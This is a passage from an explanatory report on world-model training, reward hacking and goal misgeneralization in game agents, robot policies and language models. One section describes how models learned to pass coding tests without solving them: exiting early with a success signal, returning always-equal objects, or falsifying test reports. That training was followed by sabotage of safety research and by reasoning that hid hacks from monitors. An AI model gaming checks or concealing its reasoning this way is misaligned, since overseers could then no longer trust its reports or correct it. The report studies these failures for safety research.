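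The simulator ranked the policies accurately, but its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones. The team then tested the strongest policy in less familiar scenes. The simulator correctly predicted that a new object to handle would reduce success most, a new background less, and extra objects on the table least. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, where 1 would be perfect. Such a simulator is more useful for comparing policies than for estimating how often a policy will succeed.

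The team also used edited scenes to look for dangerous behavior. In one generated video, a robot told to close a laptop closed it with scissors still on it. The real robot did the same when the team set up the scene with props.

Veo had trouble simulating contact between the robot and small objects, and in one video an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper handled another object. Each episode lasted only eight seconds, and the team says generating consistent videos of a minute or more remains a challenge. People judged the videos, so the results don't show how well an automatic scorer would have done.

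Errors of this kind can make an attempt fail as well as succeed, which may be why Veo underestimated success while other world models overestimated it. The policies had also learned from human demonstrations on real robots and had never practiced in this simulator. If they trained in it, its rankings might become less accurate, because training would favor whichever behaviors the simulator overrates. In *WoVR*, the gap between imagined and actual success grew during this kind of training.

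### Whose fault is it?

Suppose an agent in a generated forest is told to walk to a red mushroom, and the reward model gives it a score of 90. The score could be undeserved because the reward model misjudged the video or because the world model produced a false success. Or the agent could have earned the score but learned the wrong goal, such as walking to anything brightly colored. A program can't look up the mushroom's position, but other observations can help.

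The reward model is the easiest to check, since a person can watch the video without knowing the score. If the agent is standing in front of a red leaf, the scorer is wrong. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a clear case in which a vision-language model provided the rewards for a simulated assembly task. The rewards rose during training, but the policy never completed the task. The researchers could compare the rewards with the simulator's record of success. A generated forest would have no such record, so people would have to judge success themselves.

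A person can't detect a false success in the same way, because the video shows the agent beside a red mushroom. Perhaps the agent spun around until the world model happened to generate one. For a robot, researchers can check a success by running the same actions in reality or in a trusted simulator, as they did with the cup that stayed on the table. The forest exists only in the world model, but testers can give the model key presses that should fail, such as ones that walk the agent away from the mushroom. If the agent ends up beside it anyway, the world model produces success regardless of the action, like the Doom model at its lowest temperature.

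If ordinary key presses fail as they should and mushrooms appear only when the agent spins oddly, the agent is exploiting an error. Repeating the attempt with different random draws would help confirm this, since a real route to a visible mushroom should usually keep working. A single failed repetition would prove little, because the forest may also change between draws.

Testing for a wrong goal requires a situation in which the intended goal and the wrong one lead to different behavior, such as the forest with a dull brown target and a bright red mushroom nearby. If the agent walks competently to the red mushroom and the reward model correctly gives it a low score, neither the world model nor the reward model caused the error. The Veo videos contained a possible example, in which a robot told to pick up a pink brush approached a banana. The test should also include instructions to go to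 the red mushroom, to check that the agent responds to the words at all.

One fault can also lead to another. An agent that learned to spin because spinning made mushrooms appear may keep spinning in a world model without that error. Testing the world model and the scorer would then reveal no fault, and only videos from earlier in training could show where the habit came from.

The published account of SIMA 2's practice in Genie 3 reports no exploitation of this kind. It also describes no test that would have revealed it, and the reward model's scores could have risen whether or not SIMA 2 was exploiting errors. SIMA 2 has fewer means of exploiting its world than the Doom agent had, because it sees only the screen and not the world model's internal state. It could also find its way to landmarks before it practiced in Genie 3, so it had less need to exploit errors. But Ha and Schmidhuber could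 test their agent in the real Doom, where its score collapsed. SIMA 2 can't be checked this way in a forest generated by Genie 3, because there is no original forest to test it in.

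## Language models that learned to exploit their training rewards

The Doom agent's trick did no harm outside its game because its controller could only move around one room. A pretrained language model that learns to exploit a reward can do many other things, and it was trained on a lot of text about cheating. Since 2025, several research groups have examined whether learning to cheat on one kind of task changes how such a model behaves elsewhere.

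### From passing tests to wider misbehavior

One of the main results comes from the AI company Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). MacDiarmid and colleagues used programming tasks from the company's own model training, in which a program earns a reward if it passes a set of tests. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom describe this experiment and repeat it with open models at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

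Three exploits let a program pass without solving the problem. It could quit with a success signal before the tests ran, return an object that counted as equal to anything, or alter the test report so that failures appeared as passes. The model learned about these exploits either from the instructions for each task or by first training on synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and blog posts, that explained them.

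After the model learned to use the exploits, it also behaved worse in situations unrelated to programming. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that the model sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals, among other things. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for such broad effects of narrow training.

The open models learned to cheat just as readily, but the wider effects were inconsistent. Golechha and colleagues trained four models with 7 to 120 billion parameters on difficult programming problems. When the instructions described the exploits but told the models not to use them, all four still learned to use them in most runs. When only the documents described the exploits, two of the four learned to use them.

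The models with the clearest spread scored 4.0% to 6.4% on an overall measure of misalignment when the instructions described the exploits, and 5.7% to 12.8% when the documents did. Much of this misalignment came from a single test where the model could gain influence by wronging a human colleague. One model did so in 65% of attempts but scored no more than 5.5% on any other test. The researchers also ran the same training with the exploits disabled. In one model family, the larger model was clearly worse after learning to cheat, but the smaller model's increase was harder to interpret because it had drifted slightly toward misbehavior even without the exploits.

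Jose and Stastny found a more consistent effect in Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They deliberately made the tests for 103 programming problems wrong, so that a correct program would fail. The model's instructions included hints about exploits such as quitting early or copying the expected answers into the program. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, and didn't rise in runs where it never learned to cheat.

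### Telling the model that the exploit is allowed

Developers can prevent the problem by closing the exploits, but they have to know about them first. MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried more varied safety training, but their most reliable remedy, according to Jose and Stastny, was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that exploiting the task is acceptable.

In Jose and Stastny's version, the added instruction said that the model's only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking counted as aligned behavior in this case. The model still learned to cheat, but afterward it behaved about as well on the misalignment tests as models that had never learned to cheat.

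Golechha and colleagues suggest why the spread happens. A model that keeps doing something it associates with wrongdoing may generalize from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model". If the instructions allow the exploit, using it is just following them, and the training no longer favors the second conclusion. The programs and rewards can be identical with or without that permission. As with the red house at the end of the street, the reward fits more than one description of what the model is doing, and the instructions make the harmless one fit better.

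The remedy can also help when a model learns by imitation. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen 2, entirely on examples of cheating. With two of the four instructions that encouraged cheating during training, the model solved more problems correctly than it had before training. It could still learn correct syntax from the examples. Instructions unrelated to cheating worked much worse.

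Some of the evidence is unfavorable. Golechha and colleagues tried six instructions with one of their smaller models, and the highest rates of misbehavior on two tests came from runs in which the instructions permitted cheating. They later found that the training setting they had used tends to produce less spread, so there may have been little to detect.

Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the same message in advance. They trained Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses in their tests. The model then described reward hacking favorably, defended this view when challenged, and approved more of its own cheating. But after reinforcement learning, it became more misaligned than the model trained without the documents. On a combined scale from 0 to 1, the four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55,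 and the five without them between 0.25 and 0.36.

A different set of documents did shape what the model later learned. These documents linked reward hacking with judging actions by their consequences, a connection the original model didn't make. After Llama learned to cheat, it cited consequences to justify its ethical judgments much more often. Jose and Stastny infer that this kind of training can add a new association more easily than it can override an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. They tested only one model, and a larger or more specific set of documents might work better.

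Brown and Young's maze agents kept an early preference because later training never tested it. Llama's case is more troubling because the documents directly addressed the old association and appeared to have replaced it. So asking a game-playing agent what it thinks of shortcuts would be a poor way to predict how further training will change it.

### What happens when training penalizes the reasoning

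Models often reveal their cheating in their written reasoning. Golechha and colleagues could follow some of their models' cheating because the models mentioned the exploits there. A developer might want to penalize such reasoning, and Google estimated the effect of this pressure by analyzing an existing training run that had applied it.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives figures from one training run. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The run was small and not part of any production model, so these figures do not measure Gemini 4 Argon, Google's large 2026 model.

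If the signs in the solutions accurately track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start (11 silent and 89 open), there would be 126 at the end (46 silent and 80 open). A monitor that only counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while cheating rose by about a quarter. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause.

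Google avoids using its reasoning monitors' verdicts as a training signal, according to a passage of the report quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*. But reasoning can become misleading even when training doesn't penalize it. In some of Golechha and colleagues' runs, the model worked on an honest solution in its reasoning and then submitted an exploit. This happened more often when training penalized the model for drifting far from its original behavior. Golechha and colleagues compared only a few runs and don't claim to have established the cause. If the pattern holds up, it would complicate proposals like the one in *Towards VLA-Dreamer* to keep an agent close to its pretrained behavior, at least for agents that also write out their reasoning.

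Cheng adds that Gemini models, even the weaker ones, are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning when told to. This ability doesn't mean that they hide anything by default, but it is another reason to check a Gemini-based agent's reasoning against its actions.

### How much of this applies to a game-playing agent

Like these experiments, SIMA 2 uses a pretrained language model, rewards from programmed checks, and written reasoning. It is less clear whether this combination would produce the same result in a game.

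The pretrained model matters because the spread seems to depend on associations learned from text. Golechha and colleagues suspect that some open models associate cheating with wrongdoing less strongly than Anthropic's models do, or have a weaker sense of who they are. SIMA 2 started as one of the smaller Gemini models and lost some abilities in game training, so it may also generalize less. But small size alone doesn't rule out a spread, since the highest-scoring of Golechha and colleagues' models had 7 billion parameters.

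A check that looks for words on the screen has the same weakness as programming tests, because both reward a sign of success, which an agent can produce without succeeding. But the agent still has to find the exploit. In the experiments above, the researchers described the exploits in the instructions or in documents, and before training, the open models never used them unless they were described. SIMA 2 explores poorly, and nobody gives it a list of weaknesses in its success checks. But players discuss bugs and glitches in popular games at length online, so a pretrained agent may already know about some of them.

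SIMA 2's written reasoning is only loosely comparable to that of the programming models, which often wrote about an exploit before using it. SIMA 2 learned to write its reasoning from explanations of successful play, so it might use an exploit without ever mentioning it. In runs where the model didn't mention its cheating, Golechha and colleagues found less misbehavior of other kinds, and they speculate that the model had merely memorized the exploit. An unmentioned exploit might therefore be harder to notice but less likely to affect the agent's other behavior.

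SIMA 2 learned mainly by imitation, but that may not protect it from learning to cheat. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa and Khan (2026) used number puzzles in which they could check both whether the model passed the test and whether its mathematics was correct. When as little as 1% of the imitation examples contained cheating, the models learned to cheat, and the cheating resurfaced during reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning then strengthened the habit and extended it to other kinds of tasks.

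Recordings of people playing a game probably contain few attempts to fool a success check the players don't know about. SIMA 2's self-improvement loop is more vulnerable because the agent's own attempts become training data if the reward model accepts them. A consistent error, such as the one involving the forge in the invented campfire example, could easily account for more than 1% of the accepted attempts.

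SIMA 2's short tasks offer little protection against learning to cheat. Llama learned to cheat in only 24 training steps, on tasks that were single programming problems. Short tasks do limit what an agent with a bad disposition can do, since picking up a stick offers few opportunities for sabotage. That limit disappears when an agent plays for many hours, as the Gemini 4 Argon agents did in Minecraft.

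The best reason to doubt the comparison is that many game exploits don't involve any idea of cheating. An agent that walks to a forge because the reward model mistakes it for a campfire may have nothing in its experience that marks this as wrong. The success of inoculation prompting suggests that this difference matters, because the instruction changed what the exploit meant without removing the exploit. The agent could still learn a bad habit of walking to forges, but this would not change its character.

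Some game exploits look like cheating. Suppose a success check looks for the message "Wood collected", and the agent learns to type those words into the game's chat. This resembles forging a test report, and a pretrained model might treat it that way. Language models may also associate games with cheating, since a standard example in writing about reward hacking is a boat-racing agent that circled to collect points instead of finishing the race. Jose and Stastny open one of their synthetic documents with this example.

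Researchers could compare the two cases by training one copy of an agent with a check that it can fool by typing a message in the chat, another with a reward model that mistakes forges for campfires, and a third with neither flaw. They would then give all three new tasks, including some where the agent could deceive the user or damage another player's work. If only the first copy behaved worse than the third, the idea of cheating would probably be the cause. A fourth copy, trained like the first but told that typing the message is allowed, would test the remedy.

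### Visual models that guess without looking

No known study has tested this in a game. The closest 2026 work on pretrained models that process images is about visual reasoning, where the model answers questions about a picture. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained such models with deliberately imperfect rewards, varying the tasks, training method and model size, and compared the rewards with a trusted judgment of the answers. Some models learned to refuse questions whatever the image showed. Others invented visual evidence, or filled a required answer format with keywords that earned points.

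The invented evidence is the most relevant example for an agent like SIMA 2, whose written reasoning also describes what it sees. If a reward model scored the agent on that description without checking it, the agent could earn reward by writing that a red house was in front of it when there was none. SIMA 2's reward model scores the video instead, which makes this exploit harder.

Another shortcut works even when the judge is hard to fool. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that models often ignore the image and guess from language, then produce plausible reasoning about things that aren't there. SIMA 2 can earn a reward during training by correctly answering a question about the scene. If the question is what color the fire truck is, "red" will usually be correct whether or not the agent has looked. One remedy in the survey is to have the model describe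 the image first, then check whether the description supports the answer. A simpler test is to use a scene where the usual answer is wrong, such as one with a yellow fire truck.

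## Robot policies that ignore the instruction or the object

Robots that run on vision-language-action models also tend to act on what is usual. Researchers moved the object that the robot was supposed to pick up, as Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in CoinRun, and most of the robots reached for the place where the object used to be. Nobody has reported such an experiment for SIMA 2. The robot experiment is the closest tested counterpart to CoinRun in agents that started from a pretrained model. The main difference is that these robots learned by imitating demonstrations, without a reward.

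### Robots trained without instructions

One simple test is to leave the instructions out, as DeepMind did with a version of SIMA 1. In *LangForce*, researchers trained two versions of a VLA built on the pretrained model Qwen3-VL to do 24 household tasks, such as putting a can into a drawer, in the RoboCasa simulator. The version that received camera images and instructions succeeded in 47.8% of its attempts, while the version that received only the images succeeded in 44.6%.

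The small gap mainly reflects the design of the benchmark. Its test scenes look so much like the training scenes that the image alone is usually enough to identify the task, so a score of 47.8% is no evidence that a policy follows instructions. The gap tells us less about the policy that received instructions, because it may have always used them even though doing so helped little on these tasks.

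The same comparison on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, is more informative. In three of its four suites, each scene comes with a single task, and the version without instructions succeeded 86.0% to 99.6% of the time. In the fourth suite, Goal, the same arrangement of objects comes with several tasks, such as putting a bowl into a drawer or onto the stove. There the version without instructions succeeded only 9.8% of the time, compared to 97.4% for the version that had them. The suite has ten tasks, so 9.8% is about what a policy would get by picking one at random. An ordinary VLA therefore learns to use its instructions when it can't do well in training without them.

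### How much an instruction can add

*LangForce* expresses this as a limit on what the training data can teach. Let *v* be the robot's view, *l* the instruction and *a* the action in a demonstration. The entropy *H(l|v)* measures how uncertain the instruction still is to someone who has seen the view. Its unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. *H(l|a,v)* is the uncertainty that remains once the person has also seen the action. The difference between the two is the information that the action and the instruction share beyond what the view already reveals:

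$$I(a;l\mid v) = H(l\mid v) - H(l\mid a,v).$$

Uncertainty can't be negative, so the last term can only lower the result, and

$$I(a;l\mid v) \le H(l\mid v).$$

Given the view, the demonstrated actions can depend on the instruction only to the extent that the view doesn't already determine the instruction.

Suppose that a kitchen scene always comes with the instruction to open the cabinet. The probability of that instruction is 1, so its entropy is

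$$H(l\mid v) = -1\log_2 1 = 0 \text{ bits}.$$

The shared information must then be 0 too. A policy that ignores its instructions can imitate these demonstrations perfectly.

Now suppose that the scene comes half the time with an instruction to put the bowl into the drawer and half the time with one to put it onto the stove. The entropy is

$$H(l\mid v) = -\tfrac12\log_2\tfrac12 - \tfrac12\log_2\tfrac12 = 1 \text{ bit}.$$

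If the demonstrators always do what the instruction asks, the scene and the arm's movements together identify the instruction. *H(l|a,v)* is then 0, and the mutual information between the instruction and the actions, given the scene, reaches the full bit. A policy that ignores the instruction will do the wrong task about half the time, so training pushes it to use the instruction.

In CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so an agent that knew where the level ended could learn nothing more from seeing the coin. This is the 0-bit case, with the coin's position in place of the instruction and the end of the level in place of the view. Moving the coin in 2% of the levels raises the uncertainty about whether it is at the end to only about 0.14 bits. That was enough for training to separate the goal of reaching the coin from the goal of reaching the end in CoinRun,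 but not in some later grid games. A limit above zero makes this separation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

In the 0-bit case, training neither rewards nor penalizes using the instruction, so a policy might rely on the view, the instruction or both. Only a test that breaks up the usual pairings of view and instruction can show which. *LangForce* overstates the problem when it treats this case as preventing a policy from learning to use its instructions.

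### Moving the soup

Zhang, Li and colleagues ran such tests on six VLAs in *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026). They used five tasks from LIBERO's Object suite, in which a robot arm picks up a grocery item, such as a can of soup, and puts it into a basket. In the demonstrations for each task, the requested item always stands in the same place. Zhang and colleagues recorded where the gripper first closed, because a low success rate alone doesn't show whether the arm went to the wrong item or dropped the right one.

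Their first test comes from LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that alters LIBERO's tasks to expose memorization. The test swaps the requested item with another one and leaves the instruction unchanged. Five of the models closed the gripper on whatever now stood in the requested item's old place in 796 of 800 attempts, and never on the requested item itself. The sixth, π0.5, closed it on the requested item in 42 of 200 attempts and at the item's old place in 121.

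This test doesn't show why the arm returns to the old spot. The policy may be responding to the scene's resemblance to the soup task, which always ended there, or it may associate the word "soup" with that spot. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues left a scene as it was in training and asked for a different item in it. For example, the soup scene might have butter at the back of the table, whereas in the butter task it was always on the right. If the instruction asks for the butter, an arm that follows the scene goes to the soup. An arm that follows a location associated with the word "butter" goes to the right, where something else is. Only an arm that locates the butter goes to the back.

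Zhang and colleagues call it a "scene shortcut" when the robot goes to the soup and an "instruction shortcut" when it goes to the butter's old place. The table shows in how many attempts the gripper first closed at each place. The other attempts ended elsewhere.

| Model | Attempts per test | Item moved: old place | Item moved: requested item | New request: scene's usual place | New request: item's old place | New request: requested item |
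|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 200 | 0 | 167 | 30 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 199 | 0 | 3 | 191 | 0 |
| π0 | 200 | 197 | 0 | 0 | 197 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 121 | 42 | 36 | 157 | 2 |

The first three models mostly relied on the scene shortcut, while the three π models mostly relied on the instruction shortcut. In 1,000 attempts with a new request, the robots closed their grippers on the requested item twice.

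Part of the difference between the models may come from their training data. The versions of OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA in this test were specialized for the Object suite, where a policy can infer the task from the scene alone. The π models used one version for all the suites, including Goal, where a policy needs the instructions to know the task. But SmolVLA wasn't specialized for the Object suite either, and it still mostly followed the scene.

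The π models' failure is easier to miss because they change their destination when the instruction changes, but still don't go to the thing it names. SIMA 1's comparison with an agent given no instructions could have revealed a policy that acts on the scene and ignores the instruction, but it would not have revealed this failure.

### Finding the object and reaching elsewhere

These models may have lost visual grounding, the ability to find an object by its name. Zhang and colleagues investigated this by measuring how strongly attention linked the words for an object to the image patches that showed it. Attention weights determine how much each part of a network's input draws on every other part.

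All three π models started from the same pretrained model, PaliGemma, in which this link follows an object to its new position. The link still does this in π0.5. When the researchers moved a wine bottle, the share of the words' attention on its new position rose from 0% to 30%. Across nine moved objects, π0.5's attention to the object was 6.4 times the image average, compared with 0.8 to 1.5 times in four of the other models. π0 and π0-FAST lost the link during general robot training, before any training on LIBERO tasks.

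π0.5 could apparently locate the moved object, but its arm usually went elsewhere. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues blocked parts of the network. An instruction can influence the arm by two routes. It can change the image representation that the action-generating part of the network reads, or it can go to that part directly.

They blocked one route at a time in 200 attempts with moved items. They counted reaches more strictly here because in two of the five tasks the moved item stood where another task's item usually stood. By this count, the unaltered π0.5 reached the item 29 times. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to zero, while blocking the direct route raised it to 64 and increased the number of completed tasks from 15 to 81. In the original scenes, the arm reached the item in 199 of 200 attempts even with the direct route blocked.

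The direct route was therefore almost unnecessary in familiar scenes and harmful once the item had moved. To test more clearly what this route carries, the researchers sent another item's instruction through it alone in the orange juice task. The arm went to that other item's old place in 16 of 50 attempts, which it never did when the route carried the original instruction or nothing. The two routes are not perfectly separate, because words on the direct route already contain some information from the image.

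Unlike the CoinRun agent, whose actor and critic had both learned proxies, π0.5 has a working mechanism for finding the object. It also has a memory of where the object used to be, and it usually follows the memory. Training did not teach it which to follow when the two disagree, because during training they always gave the same location.

Zhang and colleagues also used the routes to correct the robot without retraining it. π0.5 plans a movement by starting from random numbers and adjusting them in several steps. Let *v* now stand for one such adjustment rather than the robot's view. The researchers compute it again with each route blocked, which gives them the contribution of the route through the image, *v*<sub>g</sub>, and that of the direct route, *v*<sub>d</sub>. They then strengthen the first and remove the second:

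$$\tilde v = v + 5v_g - v_d.$$

Across the suite's ten tasks, the arm reached the moved item in 52.6% of attempts with this correction, up from 22.0%, and the success rate rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. The corrected robot reached the moved milk carton in 46 of 50 attempts, compared with none for the unaltered robot. Success on LIBERO's original tasks fell from 96.7% to 95.2%.

The correction can only strengthen an ability the policy already has. It did not improve results for the barbecue sauce, whose name drew little of the model's attention to the right bottle. With π0, the arm reached the moved item in only 6 of 500 attempts.

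Strengthening the whole instruction worked less well. An older method compares the robot's planned movement with and without the instruction and exaggerates the difference, much as DeepMind did with SIMA 1's key presses. In π0.5 this also strengthens the memory of the soup's old location, and the arm reached the moved soup in 5 of 50 attempts, down from 21. SIMA 1's adjustment may have had the same side effect, which would not have shown up in its success rates in familiar games.

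### Three changes to the training

Other researchers have tried to prevent the shortcuts during training. Their methods all separate things that normally arrive together.

In *LangForce*, information reaches the action part only through 64 special tokens. If these come before the instruction in the input, they can carry only what is in the image. If they come after it, they can carry both. Training uses both orders and adds a bonus when the information about the action makes the instruction easier to guess than it is from the image alone:

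$$\log p(l\mid a,v) - \log p(l\mid v).$$

This raised average success from 55.2% to 66.5% in SimplerEnv, a simulator that looks different from the training data. On a physical arm, the policy picked up a block whose color was missing from its training data in 9 of 30 attempts, compared with 2 of 30 for the ordinary version.

The information limit applies to this method too. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bonus can't exceed −log *p(l|v)*, which averages *H(l|v)* if the model's guesses are accurate. Where the scene fully determines the instruction, the model can't earn a bonus. *LangForce* therefore recommends collecting demonstrations in ambiguous scenes as the more fundamental solution.

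*APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes ignored instructions to the way training begins. The part of the policy that produces actions usually starts with random weights, while the vision-language model it is attached to is already trained. A demonstration contains many images and actions but only one instruction, so the action part quickly learns to rely on images. The gradients it passes back then damage the vision-language model's language abilities. Xu and colleagues therefore freeze the vision-language model and first teach the action part to predict plausible actions from images alone. They then add the instruction and train everything together.

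To cure a visual shortcut, the method first trains the action part of the policy on images alone. This is meant to teach it which movements make sense in a scene, so that the policy then has to use the instruction to choose among them. In a simulated task of picking up objects not seen in training, this order raised success from 56% to 84%. On a physical robot, the method succeeded with such objects in 17 of 20 attempts, compared with 11 for π0.5. The policy still sometimes started the second of two tasks before finishing the first, or put an object down at a place that looked similar to the right one.

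Xu and colleagues also compared several methods on LIBERO-PRO. LangForce scored much higher than π0.5 when the request changed (48% against 1% in one suite), but lower when the object moved and the request stayed the same (11% against 20% in that suite and 4% against 38% in another). Xu and colleagues suggest that pushing the policy to depend on language suppressed the visual cues it needed to adapt. Zhang and colleagues' results raise the possibility that LangForce also strengthened the link between a word and an object's old location.

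APT averaged 27% success over both kinds of change, against 11% for π0.5. In an outside test, Zhang and colleagues ran the released APT model on three of the four suites. It succeeded in 18.8% of attempts with moved objects, compared with 31.7% for π0.5, and in 30.9% of attempts with changed requests, compared with 29.6%. The two groups' results differ most for π0.5, which Xu and colleagues found almost always failed on changed requests, so the size of APT's advantage is uncertain.

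In *LA4VLA*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) hide the images first instead of the instructions. They began by measuring the problem in an ordinary VLA trained on short movements, such as lowering an object. When the image matched the instruction, the arm moved in the correct direction 98% of the time. When the image came from a demonstration of the opposite movement, this fell to 35%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

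As a remedy, they cut existing demonstrations into about 33,000 short pieces, labeled each with a description of its movement, and trained a policy on them without images before training it normally. Average success on the simulated benchmark MetaWorld rose from 69.7% to 83.0%. It reached 79.8% when the extra training included images, so most of the gain there came from training on short, labeled movements. Hiding the images made a larger difference on a physical arm. Success over 60 attempts was 38.3% without the extra training, 48.3% when that training included images, and 81.7% when it didn't.

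After the training without images, Lin and colleagues repeated the direction test with the images still hidden. The arm followed the instruction in 95% of cases even when they gave the policy the joint positions from an opposite movement. They didn't repeat the conflicting-image test on the finished policy, so the image may regain its influence once the policy trains with images again. In the physical tasks, the scene started the same for every target, so a policy could also succeed by linking each instruction to a fixed place.

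### Wrong goal or misunderstood word

π0.5 arguably shows goal misgeneralization, because it seems to meet both of Shah and colleagues' conditions. The correction changed none of π0.5's parameters, yet the arm went from never reaching the moved milk to reaching it in 46 of 50 attempts, so the model already had the ability. Without the correction, its behavior fits the goal of picking up whatever is where the named item used to be, which coincided with the intended goal in every demonstration.

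The robot may also have misunderstood its instructions rather than learned the wrong goal. If "milk" always went with one spot on the table, the policy may have learned it as the name of that spot. A person who misreads an address and visits the wrong house doesn't have a wrong goal. The policy may also have no goal in any useful sense and just replay a movement it associates with the word, like the grid-world policy that had memorized a route.

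Two tests would help to decide between these descriptions. The first checks whether a small change, such as blocking a pathway in the neural network or a little more training, makes the robot go to the named object. If it doesn't, the failure is one of language or vision. The second checks whether the robot still reaches the wrong place when, for example, it starts from an unfamiliar position or meets a new obstacle. A policy with a proxy goal would find another way there, while a stored movement would miss. A robot that passes both tests has the abilities it needs but competently uses them for something else, which is goal misgeneralization.

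By this criterion, π0.5 passes the first test for the milk, the soup and the butter but not for the barbecue sauce, and π0 has not passed it at all. A single robot can therefore have a wrong goal for one item and a grounding problem for another, although its arm makes the same mistake with both. Zhang and colleagues report no experiment equivalent to the second test. They suggest that the robots use their cameras to refine a movement near its end, which would make them more flexible than a replayed recording. Goal misgeneralization is the better description of some of π0.5's failures, but it has not yet been established.

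π0 has lost the link between names and objects, so better preserving what it learned in pretraining could help. This would help π0.5 less, because π0.5 has kept that link and instead needs training situations where the remembered place is wrong.

### From robot arms to SIMA 2

SIMA 2 shares the conditions that produced these shortcuts, including pretraining, learning mainly by imitation, and many instructions that may have been predictable from the screen alone. Commercial games also tend to keep landmarks in fixed places, so SIMA 2 could associate "campfire" with a spot on the map, just as a robot policy associates "milk" with a spot on the table.

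SIMA 2 writes its actions as text with the same network that reads the instruction, so it has no separate action part that starts from random numbers. That may not prevent the same failure, because π0-FAST also outputs its actions as a sequence of tokens, and it went to the old place in 199 of 200 attempts. The original Gemini data in SIMA 2's training may have protected its visual grounding, but π0.5 also kept its grounding and still usually moved the arm to the wrong place.

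Other differences between these robots and SIMA 2 matter more. The robots had learned a few dozen tasks at one table, and each requested item in the Object suite had one usual place. SIMA 2 moves through large worlds and sees the same object from many angles, so it can't reach a campfire by repeating one stored movement. For most of its reinforcement learning tasks, people suggested several tasks from the same point in a game. If four suggestions were equally likely, the starting point alone would leave 2 bits of uncertainty about which task was requested, which would create strong training pressure to use the instruction.

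SIMA 2's successes in ASKA and MineDojo are the best evidence that it doesn't rely purely on remembering places, because it had not trained there and so could not remember where things were. However, an agent can look for objects in an unfamiliar world and still rely on memory in a familiar one, where memory nearly always worked. The instruction shortcut would then be most likely in the games SIMA 2 knows best, which are also where it scores highest.

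The robot results therefore make such a shortcut in SIMA 2 plausible, but they don't show how common it would be. To help find out, researchers could fairly easily train a model to guess the instruction from the screen alone, which would show how much of SIMA 2's data resembles the 0-bit case. They could also, with similarly little effort, move familiar landmarks in a game that allows it and record where the agent goes first.

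### What Google tests in its robots

The same questions apply to Google DeepMind's physical robots. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced a vision-language-action (VLA) model that can control an entire humanoid, from feet to fingers. A second model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, talks to people, plans the steps of a task and calls the VLA to carry them out. The planning model is based on Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google DeepMind, *Gemini Robotics ER 2*, 2026).

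The safety tests in these announcements mainly cover the planner. A new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, measures whether the planner refuses unsafe calls to the VLA, recognizes impossible tasks, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, describe two further tests, one for keeping to physical constraints while reasoning about a task and one for detecting people nearby. They report that ER 2 beats its predecessor and other leading models on both. They also report that it stopped a humanoid when a person came near and resumed work only once the area was clear.

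Google publishes these comparisons as a chart, with details in a separate safety technical report. The figures in Hansen and Xu's text measure how well ER 2 follows a task's progress. It assigned video frames to the correct one of five stages 57.4% of the time, compared with about 20% for guessing if the stages were equally common. A planner that tracks progress well could detect when the VLA has picked up the wrong object. In the model card, Google tells users not to rely on ER 2 for safety-critical work, and Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* notes that stopping for people is not a guaranteed safety-rated system.

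An outside test, *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026), gives reason for caution about refusals because the models' refusals in chat did not persist when they controlled a robot. It compared seven leading models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash but not ER 2, in text, in simulation and on a real two-armed robot. The five unsafe tasks included putting a screwdriver into a toaster and putting a "black brick", which was actually a lithium power bank, into a pot of water. As with the arms that located an object but reached elsewhere, the models' good judgment in one setting did not reliably carry over to their actions in another.

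The power bank task comes closest to separating an intended goal from a proxy. A model that refuses only when the wording sounds dangerous would pass many safety tests, but it would put the power bank into the water. Google's announcements and model card describe no test designed to separate the two. To check whether a robot stops for people or for upright human shapes, one could place a mannequin in full view and a real person half hidden behind a box. To test the VLA, one could move the watering can in Google's demonstration to a shelf where it has never stood, put something else in its old place, and ask for the can.

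## Gemini 4 Argon agents playing Minecraft for 27 hours

In Google's robots, one model plans in words and another, trained on demonstrations, moves the arms. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026), which Google DeepMind published in October 2026, describes an experiment that used no such second model. Four copies of a general-purpose coding agent had one goal, to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss. Google had not built the agent for Minecraft, although Gemini 4 Argon had learned a great deal about the game from its training data.

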